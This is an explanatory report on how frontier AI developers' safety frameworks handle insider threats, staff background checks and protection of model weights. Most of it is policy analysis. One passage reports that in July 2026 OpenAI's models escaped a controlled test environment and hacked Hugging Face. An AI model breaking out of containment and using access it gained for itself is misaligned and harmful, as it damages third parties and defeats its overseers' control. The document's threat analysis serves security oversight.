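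1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and did not exempt those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team physical access to the machines and have the access logs altered to hide it.
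4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running machine. Anthropic had itself published a paper on what would prevent this, and most of its recommendations were not standard practice.

Habryka inferred the second and fourth steps from public information and had no evidence from inside the data centres. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. He objected that Anthropic's policy promised something the company wasn't doing, though he didn't consider its choice especially reckless.

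Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss specific partners. According to Habryka, Clinton then added briefly that the May amendment dealt with the concern. Both replies can be true, but Anthropic's assurance is weaker with the second than with the first alone. Anthropic could apply the whole standard in every data centre and still not protect against the people Habryka had in mind, if they counted as sophisticated insiders.

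### Does an "insider" have to work for Anthropic?

Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, defended the broad reading, under which an insider is anyone with authorized access, regardless of employer. He cited a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and argued that such people form a natural category, that they are hard to defend against, and that a company already has its own reasons to keep them "relatively contained and vetted". He mentioned vetting only in passing, as a general reason why further protection would add little, and did not describe any checks that Anthropic carries out.

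Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber outsiders in the excluded group. Another participant searched RAND's 2024 report for the word "insider". The report gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which suggests there could be others, but it mentions only employees almost everywhere else.

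Later in the exchange, Karnofsky narrowed his position, saying he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights and did not know why the footnote referred to "systems that process" them. He considered in scope any partner staff who had physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he added that the judgment wasn't his to make. On this reading, the May amendment doesn't address most of Habryka's argument, and the dispute depends on whether those staff could extract the weights.

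The participants did not resolve this technical question. One cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which are designed so that Amazon's own operators cannot log in and see customer data. An outside security firm had reviewed them. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

Corporate espionage teams are in scope under the policy. Third-party data centres are not exempt either, because Anthropic must document how its models meet the criteria even in a partner's environment. The wording supports Habryka's reading of "insider" but does not settle the matter. The footnote explains the phrase "internal employees", and an Amazon technician is not an internal employee of Anthropic. But the footnote's definitions refer only to access and never mention an employer.

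Another exclusion might help Anthropic more. It covers about ten non-state actors that have "state-level resourcing or backing" and can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. Habryka objected that nobody would need such an attack to steal weights from their own data centre. But the exclusion depends on the attacker's capabilities, not its method, so it might cover a very large technology company, though Anthropic has not published the list of actors.

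Habryka suggested that Anthropic explicitly exempt the major cloud providers, use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least clearly define "insider". Karnofsky said he would press for clarification in the next version. He had also come to doubt that the policy's level of detail was a good idea.

### The exclusion after version 3

The next version, the February 2026 rewrite, changed the effect of such an exclusion. The old policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards in time, so the list of attackers in scope helped determine when the company would have to pause.

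Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer has a section for the ASL-3 Security Standard, which used to contain the footnote. It covers the safety levels in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs", which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July. Anthropic's update notes for versions 3.0 to 3.2 do not mention sophisticated insiders, so they do not show whether Anthropic kept the exclusion.

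## What has OpenAI said about screening and monitoring its staff?

OpenAI stated in a May 2026 framework that it screens its employees and contractors. The statement takes up half a sentence, and OpenAI does not explain there what the screening involves. Its earlier frameworks covered who could access its models, but not how the company decided whom to trust with them. Anthropic did not state that it screened its staff in any of its security standards from 2023 to 2025.

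### December 2023: "a limited nameset of people"

OpenAI (2023) published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. Under it, the company would rate each model's risk from "low" to "critical" in four areas, including cybersecurity and help with biological weapons. It would rate each model twice, once with safeguards and once without. The rating without safeguards would determine how well OpenAI had to protect the model, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

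OpenAI promised to harden its security against theft once a model reached "high" on that rating, or once it forecast that a model would. It wrote that this "might require" immediately restricting model weights and algorithmic secrets to "a limited nameset of people", with a strict approval process.

A list of names can be stricter than the job-based rule in the White House commitments. But OpenAI committed only to the goal of preventing theft. The list was an example of what its security team might choose, and that team would also assess whether the controls were good enough. The company did not mention insiders or checks on staff. It said employees might see redacted versions of safety reports because of "internal compartmentalization of research work", so it seems to have already limited which employees could see some of its research.

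### June 2024: how an employee gets access

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) contains a much fuller account of access to the weights. The company had built a service called AccessManager, which works like this:

1. An employee searches for the resource she needs, and GPT-4 suggests a role that would give her access to it. The aim is to steer people towards specific roles and away from broad ones that carry permissions they don't need.
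2. The request goes to the approvers that OpenAI's policy sets for that resource. For storage that holds model weights, more than one person must approve.
3. The permission expires after a set time unless she renews it.

OpenAI described this system as already running, almost a year before Anthropic reported that its own two-party control was in place. OpenAI also required several people to approve changes to the code that runs its research infrastructure. It blocked outgoing network traffic except to listed destinations, which would also hinder an insider with approved access.

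OpenAI wrote that its protections for model weights "may include" these controls, and that research sometimes requires exceptions, with other controls to compensate. It also withheld all details of how it detects theft. This is sensible, since a disloyal employee could read the post, but it means outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI monitors how its staff behave or only network traffic. A security consultancy had tested the research environment by trying to break in, but OpenAI did not say whether the testers started with an employee's access, as RAND recommends.

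In another 2024 post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI proposed six measures to add to existing controls. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists them as trusted computing for AI chips, network isolation, data-centre security, AI-specific audits, AI for cyber defence, and continued security research. None of these headings concerns staff vetting.

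### February 2025: the White House phrase again

Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which claimed "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect OpenAI's research infrastructure, including unreleased weights. The wording is almost the same as in the White House commitment, except that it describes the investments as already made. OpenAI added that it had strict access controls and tested its defences, but it did not describe the programme for detecting insider threats that the White House text had also called for.

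In an undated job advertisement, OpenAI sought an "Insider Risk Investigator" as part of its "commitment to the White House". The investigator would analyse anomalous activity, so OpenAI evidently wanted people as well as software to follow up on warning signs.

OpenAI's March 2025 post *Security on the Path to AGI* discusses attacks on employees, but not attacks by employees or staff screening. The company had recently identified a phishing campaign aimed at its staff and had hired SpecterOps, a security firm, to simulate attacks on its systems.

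### April 2025: version 2 and its appendix on security

Version 2 of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced the beta on 15 April. An appendix sets out the security practices that OpenAI "will require" for models with High capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Several of them concern staff:

- OpenAI's analysis of possible attacks must cover "both external and internal threats".
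- Access depends on a person's job and need to know, and OpenAI regularly audits it.
- Access to models "must be strictly limited" and "may require additional approvals".
- Employees must log in with more than one proof of identity, on devices the company manages. OpenAI logs and reviews their access.
- Several people should approve any change to critical infrastructure.

The framework mentioned internal adversaries for the first time and made limits on access mandatory. But it no longer included the list of named people, and it still said only that OpenAI "may require" further approval. This was weaker than the practice OpenAI had reported in June 2024, when access to weights already needed several approvals, so the company could have dropped that practice without breaking its own framework.

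It isn't entirely clear how binding the rest of the appendix is. OpenAI introduces the safeguards as illustrative and says they shouldn't be treated as a definitive list, but the main text requires security controls that meet the appendix's standard whenever a model reaches High capability. Most likely, the security practices are mandatory and OpenAI decides how to carry them out.

The appendix does not include staff screening or training. The word "vetting" appears once, applied to suppliers and software libraries. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI proposes "trust-based access", under which it might verify a customer's identity before letting them use a model's more dangerous capabilities, but the framework contains no equivalent check for employees.

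AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the appendix for listing principles, such as least privilege (giving people only the access they need), that don't let readers judge how secure the company is. The post called for OpenAI to name the attackers it planned to withstand, as Anthropic does, and suggested a stronger principle of making it really hard even for staff to download the weights. The criticism is fair for most of the list. The login rules are more specific, but they do little against insiders.

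### Stricter words for suppliers

OpenAI has been much more specific about its suppliers' staff than about its own. Its *Supplier Security Measures*, updated in June 2025, form part of its contracts with suppliers. A supplier must run pre-employment background screening on everyone who will handle OpenAI's data or help deliver the work, as far as local law allows. It must also verify their identities, train them every year and bind them to confidentiality. It may not use staff in countries under comprehensive US sanctions or in areas of active armed conflict. OpenAI can run its own checks on these workers at any time, with extra screening for those who work remotely.

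OpenAI probably runs background checks on its own employees too, since it would be odd to require all this of an outside accountant but not of the engineers who train its models. But this is an inference from a contract with an outside party, and OpenAI has made no comparable promise about its own staff in its safety frameworks.

An undated statement about OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with governments, comes closer. Under the heading "Strict Personnel Oversight", OpenAI promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of all personnel with access to its systems, intellectual property and models, and said nobody would get access without its direct approval. This does connect oversight of people to access to models. However, oversight is not the same as screening, and OpenAI was explaining how it would protect its technology in foreign partnerships, so it may have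 been thinking mainly of partners' staff.

### What the press reported in 2025

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security to protect itself from corporate espionage. The changes included "enhanced vetting of staff" and stricter controls on sensitive information, according to several unnamed people close to the company. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces the start of the report, says the effort began the previous year and sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

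The allegation against DeepSeek is a weak reason for vetting employees. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), DeepSeek was alleged to have trained its model on data from ChatGPT, a technique called distillation. A competitor can do this from outside by sending a chatbot large numbers of questions, and checks on OpenAI's staff would not prevent it. OpenAI may have had other reasons to worry about insiders, or the episode may have made the company more cautious in general.

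The sources also described compartmented projects, under a policy called "information tenting". Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only employees admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space. One person complained to the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing", and the company has reportedly refined the system since. Nothing in the account suggests that employees had to pass a background check to join the project.

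An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs", according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. OpenAI also said it was not responding to a specific breach. In the quoted statement, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the stricter vetting. The claim that vetting became stricter therefore rests on unnamed sources, and the published accounts do not specify which checks OpenAI added.

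OpenAI confirmed to The Information that it had made changes to its insider-risk team. *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* (Zafar) summarises The Information's report that the company had dismissed some of the people whose job was to keep model weights and other secrets from leaking. The article is undated, but its reference to US export rules announced "earlier this year" suggests 2025. OpenAI's confirmation is good evidence that the team existed. The dismissals don't show that the company cared less about insider risk afterwards, since a company may also dismiss investigators to replace them.

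### May 2026: "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened"

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements. Its table of security measures has a row on insider threats, a heading that matches one in the EU Code of Practice. The row begins, "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened and subject to regular training." OpenAI adds that it monitors internally for anomalous activity to identify risks early, and that it runs models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) with outgoing traffic restricted by default.

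The sentence covers a wide group. It includes contractors, and it has no exception for senior staff or for people with special access. But "screened" leaves most of what matters open:

- **What OpenAI checks.** Looking at a passport would count as screening, and so would a month-long investigation of someone's finances and foreign contacts.
- **When it checks.** OpenAI does not specify that screening comes before a person starts work or gets access. "Regular" applies to the training, so a single check would be enough. That would fall short of RAND's SL3 benchmark for people with weight access.
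- **Who does the checking.** For contractors it could be the supplier that employs them, under the contract terms described above.
- **What happens next.** OpenAI names no finding that would cost someone a job or a permission.

OpenAI also does not tie weight access to screening or promise closer checks for people who have that access. Other rows of the table cover the weights, which OpenAI protects with encryption, monitoring and access controls such as approval by several people. Only "authorized personnel" can reach the weights through an interface, and OpenAI regularly reviews the controls on that access. Everyone with weight access has passed some check, because all personnel have, but an engineer who can copy the weights may have had the same check as a recruiter.

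The statement on monitoring is just as ambiguous, because OpenAI doesn't specify whose anomalous activity it looks for. The heading suggests employees, but the next sentence, on sandboxes, is about running models, so the company may also have meant AI agents that misbehave.

The table compares the three frameworks. As before, "not mentioned" does not mean that the company lacks the measure.

| Measure | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
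|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of staff | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Employees and contractors "are screened" |
| Limits on who has access | A list of named people, which security "might require" | Required, based on job and need to know | Interface access for "authorized personnel" only |
| Approval for weight access | A strict process, which security "might require" | "may require additional approvals" | Multi-party approval, given as an example |
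| Monitoring of staff | Not mentioned | Access logged and reviewed | Monitoring for "anomalous activity" |
| Training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Regular |

### Which framework the law can enforce

OpenAI now maintains both frameworks. It says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties. OpenAI designates it as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. The full EU framework may therefore describe screening in more detail, but only the summary is public.

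California can enforce OpenAI's sentence on screening under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy, so its rules on need-to-know access aren't enforceable in the same way unless OpenAI repeats them in the legal document. However, the sentence on screening is very hard to break. OpenAI would violate it by screening nobody or leaving out its contractors, but screening people badly would hardly count as a violation.

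The framework's legal status makes it harder for OpenAI to withdraw the claim quietly. OpenAI commits to reassess the framework at least once a year and to publish any material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. If OpenAI deleted the word "screened" and considered the deletion material, it should appear among the published changes.

### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and announcing new security protocols, Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Abdullahi wrote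 in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that the test was whether the next version would make the emergency safeguards permanent. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished rewrite by mid-November.

Version 2 set no security standard for models with Critical capability, the level above High. Such a standard might have included new personnel measures. OpenAI had promised to halt development of these models until it set one, and had written that its approach to them must withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

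The security measures OpenAI then described were technical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of weights, more monitoring, and sandboxed execution. Some of these would also hinder a disloyal engineer, but none involves screening staff or reducing the number of people with access. In a post of 18 August, OpenAI announced higher security standards for the environments in which it trains and tests models, and said it had paused research runs that could reach the internet.

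This emphasis is understandable, since the intruder in July was a model using access it had gained for itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes monitoring that now covers every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. OpenAI presents the monitoring as a way to catch mistakes and unsafe behaviour by models. It could also expose an employee who asked a model to help steal the weights, if the people reviewing the alerts were looking for that.

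## What has Google DeepMind said about background checks and insider risk?

Google DeepMind first included background checks in its safety framework in version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, six weeks before OpenAI announced that its personnel "are screened". Version 3.1 mentions the checks twice, once as an example of what a higher level of security "may include" and once among the controls Google already has. The three earlier versions covered the protection of model weights but not the screening of staff.

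### May 2024: five levels of locking people out

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centres on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Version 1.0, dated 17 May 2024, also set out the company's own five security levels. The table shows how each level would limit access to the model's weights and which level on RAND's scale Google DeepMind considered roughly equivalent.

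| Level | Who could reach the weights | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Anyone whom ordinary company controls allow | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | A limited group, for the most valuable models | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody alone, except the "core research team" and people with a business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers on hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | 4 |
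| 4: Advanced protection | Generally no human, even with a colleague's help | 5 |

Level 2 resembles multi-party authorization, but it exempts the researchers who probably work with the weights most. Level 3 controls the computers used by developers who keep their access to the weights. The "trust" in its name refers to the workstation, and Google DeepMind did not explain how it would decide which developers to trust. Level 4 would make vetting much less important because hardly anyone could open the weights, though somebody would still have to maintain the hardware and software that kept people out.

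The company also considered employees who misuse a model without stealing it. For some dangerous capabilities, it proposed protecting against "inappropriate internal access" with measures such as automated monitoring and logging when many staff use a model. It did not mention background checks, although US prosecutors had charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets two months earlier.

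Google DeepMind had not yet assigned these security levels to particular capabilities, so no test result would have triggered the lockdown at level 2. But it promised to pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if a model came close to a critical capability before suitable safeguards were ready.

### 2025: RAND's levels without RAND's measures

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (4 February 2025) replaced the company's own security levels with RAND's and assigned one to each dangerous capability. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI development, and SL4 for models that could automate it completely. It did not mention insiders, screening or any other measure for staff, and it dropped the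 lockdown of unilateral access that had been part of the old levels.

RAND does not include insiders among the attackers SL2 should stop, so the security Google DeepMind recommended for a model that could help cause mass casualties did not have to address theft by an employee. Google DeepMind said it chose SL2 because the people such a model would help most, those with few resources, "are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat". This is reasonable for outsiders, but an employee needs few resources to steal weights she can already access, and she could pass them to someone who would use them.

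It is harder to tell whether the standard had fallen. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind matched even its level 1 roughly to RAND's third level, which suggests SL2 was a lower standard. But the match was approximate, and the company had not committed to level 1 for any capability.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, dated 22 September 2025, kept level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks and added it for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The company now listed measures that each level "may include". Those for level 2 were general, such as authentication, physical security and "detection of & response to suspected malicious activity". The last could cover an engineer copying weights, but Google DeepMind did not specify whether it meant employees or intruders.

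This version brought back limits on acting alone, but only at level 3, where further measures might "prevent unilateral access". Google DeepMind recommended that level for models that had substantially accelerated AI development. The version still did not mention screening or insiders.

### What Security Level 2+ adds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) raised the recommendation for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to a new "Security Level 2+". This level takes RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against two groups: insiders, and "well-resourced non-state external actors". The company wrote that the additions "may include, for example":

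- teams that work only on insider risk;
- "background checks and ID verification for personnel with sensitive access";
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- a rule that systems handle untrusted inputs only in sandboxes;
- tests that simulate well-resourced attackers;
- a search for intruders, backed by a team that can respond at any hour.

Google DeepMind could have recommended RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. For weapons, it explained that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be as good at stealing model weights as those attackers. The company had given the same reason for level 2 in September 2025, so this explains why the level stayed below 3 but not why it rose. In the change log, the company says only that the new level is meant to protect against "non-state actors and insider threats".

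The phrase about background checks is more specific than OpenAI's "screened" because it names two kinds of check. It also applies them to the right people. In the earlier example, the engineer who can copy the weights clearly has "sensitive access", while the recruiter probably does not. Anthropic's amended standard of May 2025, by contrast, promised protection against the recruiter but not the engineer.

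Google DeepMind does not define "sensitive access". The term might cover only people who can open the weights, or also those who know valuable training techniques or can change the code that controls access. The company also doesn't say what a background check examines, whether it repeats the check after hiring someone, whether contractors are checked, or what an insider risk team would do.

Version 3.1 keeps the measures against acting alone at level 3. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, the examples therefore include checking the engineer's background but not requiring a second person to approve her access. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections, which it designed for a similar danger, described second-person approval in detail but did not mention background checks. Google may well require a second approval in practice, since it lists access restrictions among its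 existing controls without describing them.

### Checks Google already makes, or checks it might add?

The wording "may include, for example" would not, on its own, amount to a claim that Google DeepMind checks anyone, because a company could meet Security Level 2+ with other measures and without running background checks.

Two pages later, the company judges that the risks of "insider misuse" are "effectively addressed by our baseline controls (such as background checks and access restrictions)" and that "additional mitigations beyond these established safeguards are not required". This is a claim that Google already runs background checks on at least some of its staff, since it calls the safeguards "established".

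"Baseline" means different things in the two passages, which is why background checks are an addition in one and part of the baseline in the other. In the definition of Security Level 2+, it means RAND's SL2, which does not include background checks, so any company that makes them has gone beyond that baseline. In the passage on misuse, it means the controls that Google applies anyway. Google could therefore count its existing checks towards the new level without changing how it treats any employee.

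It is also possible that Google gives all new staff an ordinary check and would add a closer one for people with sensitive access. The wording allows for this, but Google does not promise it. Google DeepMind most likely described some existing checks without committing to any new ones.

Those existing checks probably apply across Google, not just to Google DeepMind. In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI points out that the framework refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". A company-wide check is unlikely to have been designed with model weights in mind, although it could be stricter for some jobs.

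### Misusing a model and stealing it

The passage on insider misuse is in the deployment part of the framework, so it most likely concerns an employee who uses a model on Google's own systems to plan an attack. The framework requires safeguards against such use before Google releases a model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it. An employee might therefore get help from a model that would refuse the same request from a customer. Background checks and access restrictions are the only protections Google DeepMind names against this.

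Background checks offer weak protection here because they reveal a person's past but cannot show what that person will later ask a model to do. Monitoring would be more useful, and Google DeepMind proposed it in version 1.0 of its framework. In version 3.1, the company says it will "monitor for potential future risks related to insider misuse", which seems to mean tracking how the risk develops rather than reading what employees type. Its rules on AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) require safeguards for some internal uses. Those rules give monitoring as an example of a safeguard, but they deal mainly with misbehaviour by the model.

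Google DeepMind considers its existing controls sufficient against misuse but recommends further measures against theft. Both judgements could be right, because a thief has a permanent copy of the model that she can strip of its safeguards and share, while an employee who misuses a model at work depends on a system that Google can monitor and switch off. But the company does not give this explanation, and it does not publish the assessment behind its claim that the existing controls are effective.

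The framework's definition of misuse makes the distinction less clear. A footnote near the beginning defines misuse as harm done with "deployed or exfiltrated models". Exfiltrated means stolen, so an employee who stole the weights and used them to cause harm would also be misusing the model. The existing controls would then be enough against that employee, and it would be unclear why Google DeepMind recommended more. The narrower reading fits the passage's position in the document better.

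The table compares the four versions. "None" means that Google DeepMind included no such wording in that version.

| Version | Security level for a model that could help make weapons | Words on limiting staff access | Words on screening and insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Not yet assigned | Tools to "disallow unilateral access" outside the core research team | None on screening; protection against "inappropriate internal access" |
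| 2.0 (February 2025) | RAND SL2 | None | None |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Level 2 | "identity and access management practices"; at level 3, measures to "prevent unilateral access" | None |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Level 2+ | The same, plus "access restrictions" as an existing control | "dedicated insider risk teams"; background checks as an example for level 2+ and as an existing control |

### How firm is the recommendation?

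In version 3.1, Google DeepMind left itself several ways to apply less than the recommended security level. The GovAI commentary welcomes this version because the company "commits to a higher security standard" for misuse risks, but "commits" is too strong.

Google DeepMind adopts the goals and principles of RAND's security levels but not the benchmarks, the only part that includes background checks. It supports this choice by quoting RAND's warning about the benchmarks, and this is a fair way to use the scale. But when Google DeepMind recommends level 3 or 4 for a model that speeds up or automates AI research, it does not adopt RAND's staff screening, though it notes that both levels "may include" measures from level 2+.

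RAND defined no level between SL2 and SL3, so Security Level 2+ has no corresponding RAND goal. RAND specifies the number of attackers, their time limit and their budget, but Google DeepMind describes the outside attackers at level 2+ only as "well-resourced". Google DeepMind also does not specify how reliably the additional measures should stop these attackers or an insider.

Each level is also the minimum that Google DeepMind thinks "the field of frontier AI should apply" to models with a given capability. The company argues that these recommendations will work only if every frontier developer follows them. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2.0, called this a "collective-action problem". If a thief can steal an equally capable model from a careless competitor, Google's precautions do little to prevent the resulting harm.

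This argument is stronger for burdensome measures than for background checks. Isolating the weights from researchers could slow a company down while its competitors carried on, so it has some reason to wait for them. Checking the people with sensitive access is a comparatively small burden, and Google evidently makes some checks already. The company has also softened its position. In version 2.0 it warned that its adoption of the framework "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar protocols, but it dropped that warning in version 3.0.

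When a model reaches a critical capability, Google DeepMind can continue to develop or release it if the weights have the recommended level of security, or if it decides that its security is adequate for another reason. The widest exception applies when its security matches that "applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles".

If a competitor protected an equally capable model at SL2, with no measures against insiders, Google DeepMind could judge SL2 adequate for its own model and leave out everything the plus sign added. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful would set the standard for all of them. The exception makes some sense, since extra protection achieves less when a similar model is easy to steal elsewhere. But developers rarely publish enough about their security for anyone to make the comparison well. Google DeepMind also does not specify whose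 models it would compare, so it could use its own.

Google DeepMind can also set aside the recommended security level if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, in which case vetting the people who guard them would no longer matter. It says that its security in practice "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels. It chooses specific measures only when a model reaches the capability in question, so the framework does not specify which staff checks would apply.

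The company also does not identify who would decide that lower security was adequate. Version 2.0 named three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would review its response to a model nearing a critical capability. The names appear in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI policy documents. Version 3.1 has a new governance section, but it names no bodies. The GovAI commentary criticises the section for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

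### Since April 2026

Google DeepMind drew little attention to the new wording. It announced version 3.1 in a short note added to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), its September 2025 blog post about version 3.0. The note covers the new thresholds for less extreme risks and the fuller description of risk management, but not Security Level 2+ or background checks.

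Version 3.1 of the framework appears to be the latest. It is the newest version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, and it was still current on 23 September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google has not published a separate compliance framework, so any change to its wording on staff would most likely appear in the next version of this framework.

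Google DeepMind also relies on security practices that it describes outside its safety framework. In version 3.1, it refers to documentation on Google's shared infrastructure and to the Secure AI Framework, Google's general approach to protecting AI systems. It lists six core elements of the Secure AI Framework, including "strong security foundations", automated defences and risk assessments. None of the six is about choosing or checking staff, although "detection and response" could apply to an insider. The company also has testers try to break into its infrastructure, but it does not say whether any start with an employee's access.

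The recommendation for Security Level 2+ may already apply to Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model whose safety report Google published in October 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the summary of the model's safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". If those thresholds include a critical capability for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google would have had to apply Security Level 2+ or judge some other level adequate. The chapter on safety and security mitigations in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has headings on training, safeguards during use, enforcement against users' accounts, control of the AI itself and trusted access, but none that refers to Google's staff or the security of the weights.

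## What do Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others say?

Amazon says in its safety framework that it requires background checks for all employees. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made similar statements in their frameworks more than a year later. Meta and Microsoft limit who can access their model weights but do not mention screening staff. xAI, which makes the Grok models, refers to "personnel safeguards" without explaining them.

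The table gives the main wording about staff from four frameworks: Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI's has the same title), xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. For Cohere (a Canadian company that builds models for businesses), NVIDIA (a chipmaker), and Magic (a start-up that builds coding models), it gives wording about the security of model weights that METR quoted in December 2025.

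| Developer | Document | Words on staff | Kinds of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, early 2025 | "Employment at Amazon requires background checks" | Screening, limits on access, monitoring, reporting and training |
| Microsoft | *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2026 | Security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | Limits on access; reporting of concerns about the framework |
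| xAI | *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, 30 June 2026 | "encryption, access restrictions, and personnel safeguards" | Limits on access, monitoring; possibly screening |
| Meta | *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, 7 April 2026 | "heightened access controls to model weights" | Limits on access; reporting of breaches of the framework |
| Cohere | *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, February 2025 | Access to unreleased weights is "even more strenuously restricted" | Limits on access |
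| NVIDIA | *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, quoted December 2025 | "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" | Limits on access |
| Magic | *AGI Readiness Policy*, quoted December 2025 | "Internal compartmentalization" | Limits on access, conditional on the model's abilities |

### Amazon's checks on everyone it hires

Amazon's framework has no date, but METR was linking to it in March 2025. The claims about staff are in an appendix on the company's general security practices. Amazon requires background checks as far as local law allows. It monitors employees' access to sensitive material for unusual patterns, and a security team investigates possible risks. It also trains staff in security and encourages them to report anything suspicious, on a "no blame" principle.

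Amazon's checks cover every employee, including engineers who can copy the model weights. Amazon does not say whether it checks those engineers more closely than warehouse workers, what a check involves, or whether it repeats checks later. The word "employment" also seems to exclude contractors, whom OpenAI explicitly included in its vaguer claim that personnel "are screened".

Amazon gives code repositories, wiki pages and design documents as examples of the material it monitors. These wouldn't normally hold model weights, but they could easily hold the training techniques that RAND calls algorithmic insights. Amazon protects the models through permission groups. An engineer or data scientist must belong to the right group, and log in with a hardware token on a company-managed device, before working on any model system or data. Amazon updates permissions automatically as people's jobs and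 on-call duties change.

Amazon says a second person must take part in every code change and in "more sensitive operations", but does not specify whether these operations include copying the weights. It also says it encrypts the "local, temporary copies of model data" that staff use for experiments. If "model data" includes weights, some employees may be able to work with copies of them outside the main training systems. Encryption would not protect those copies from an employee who has permission to decrypt them.

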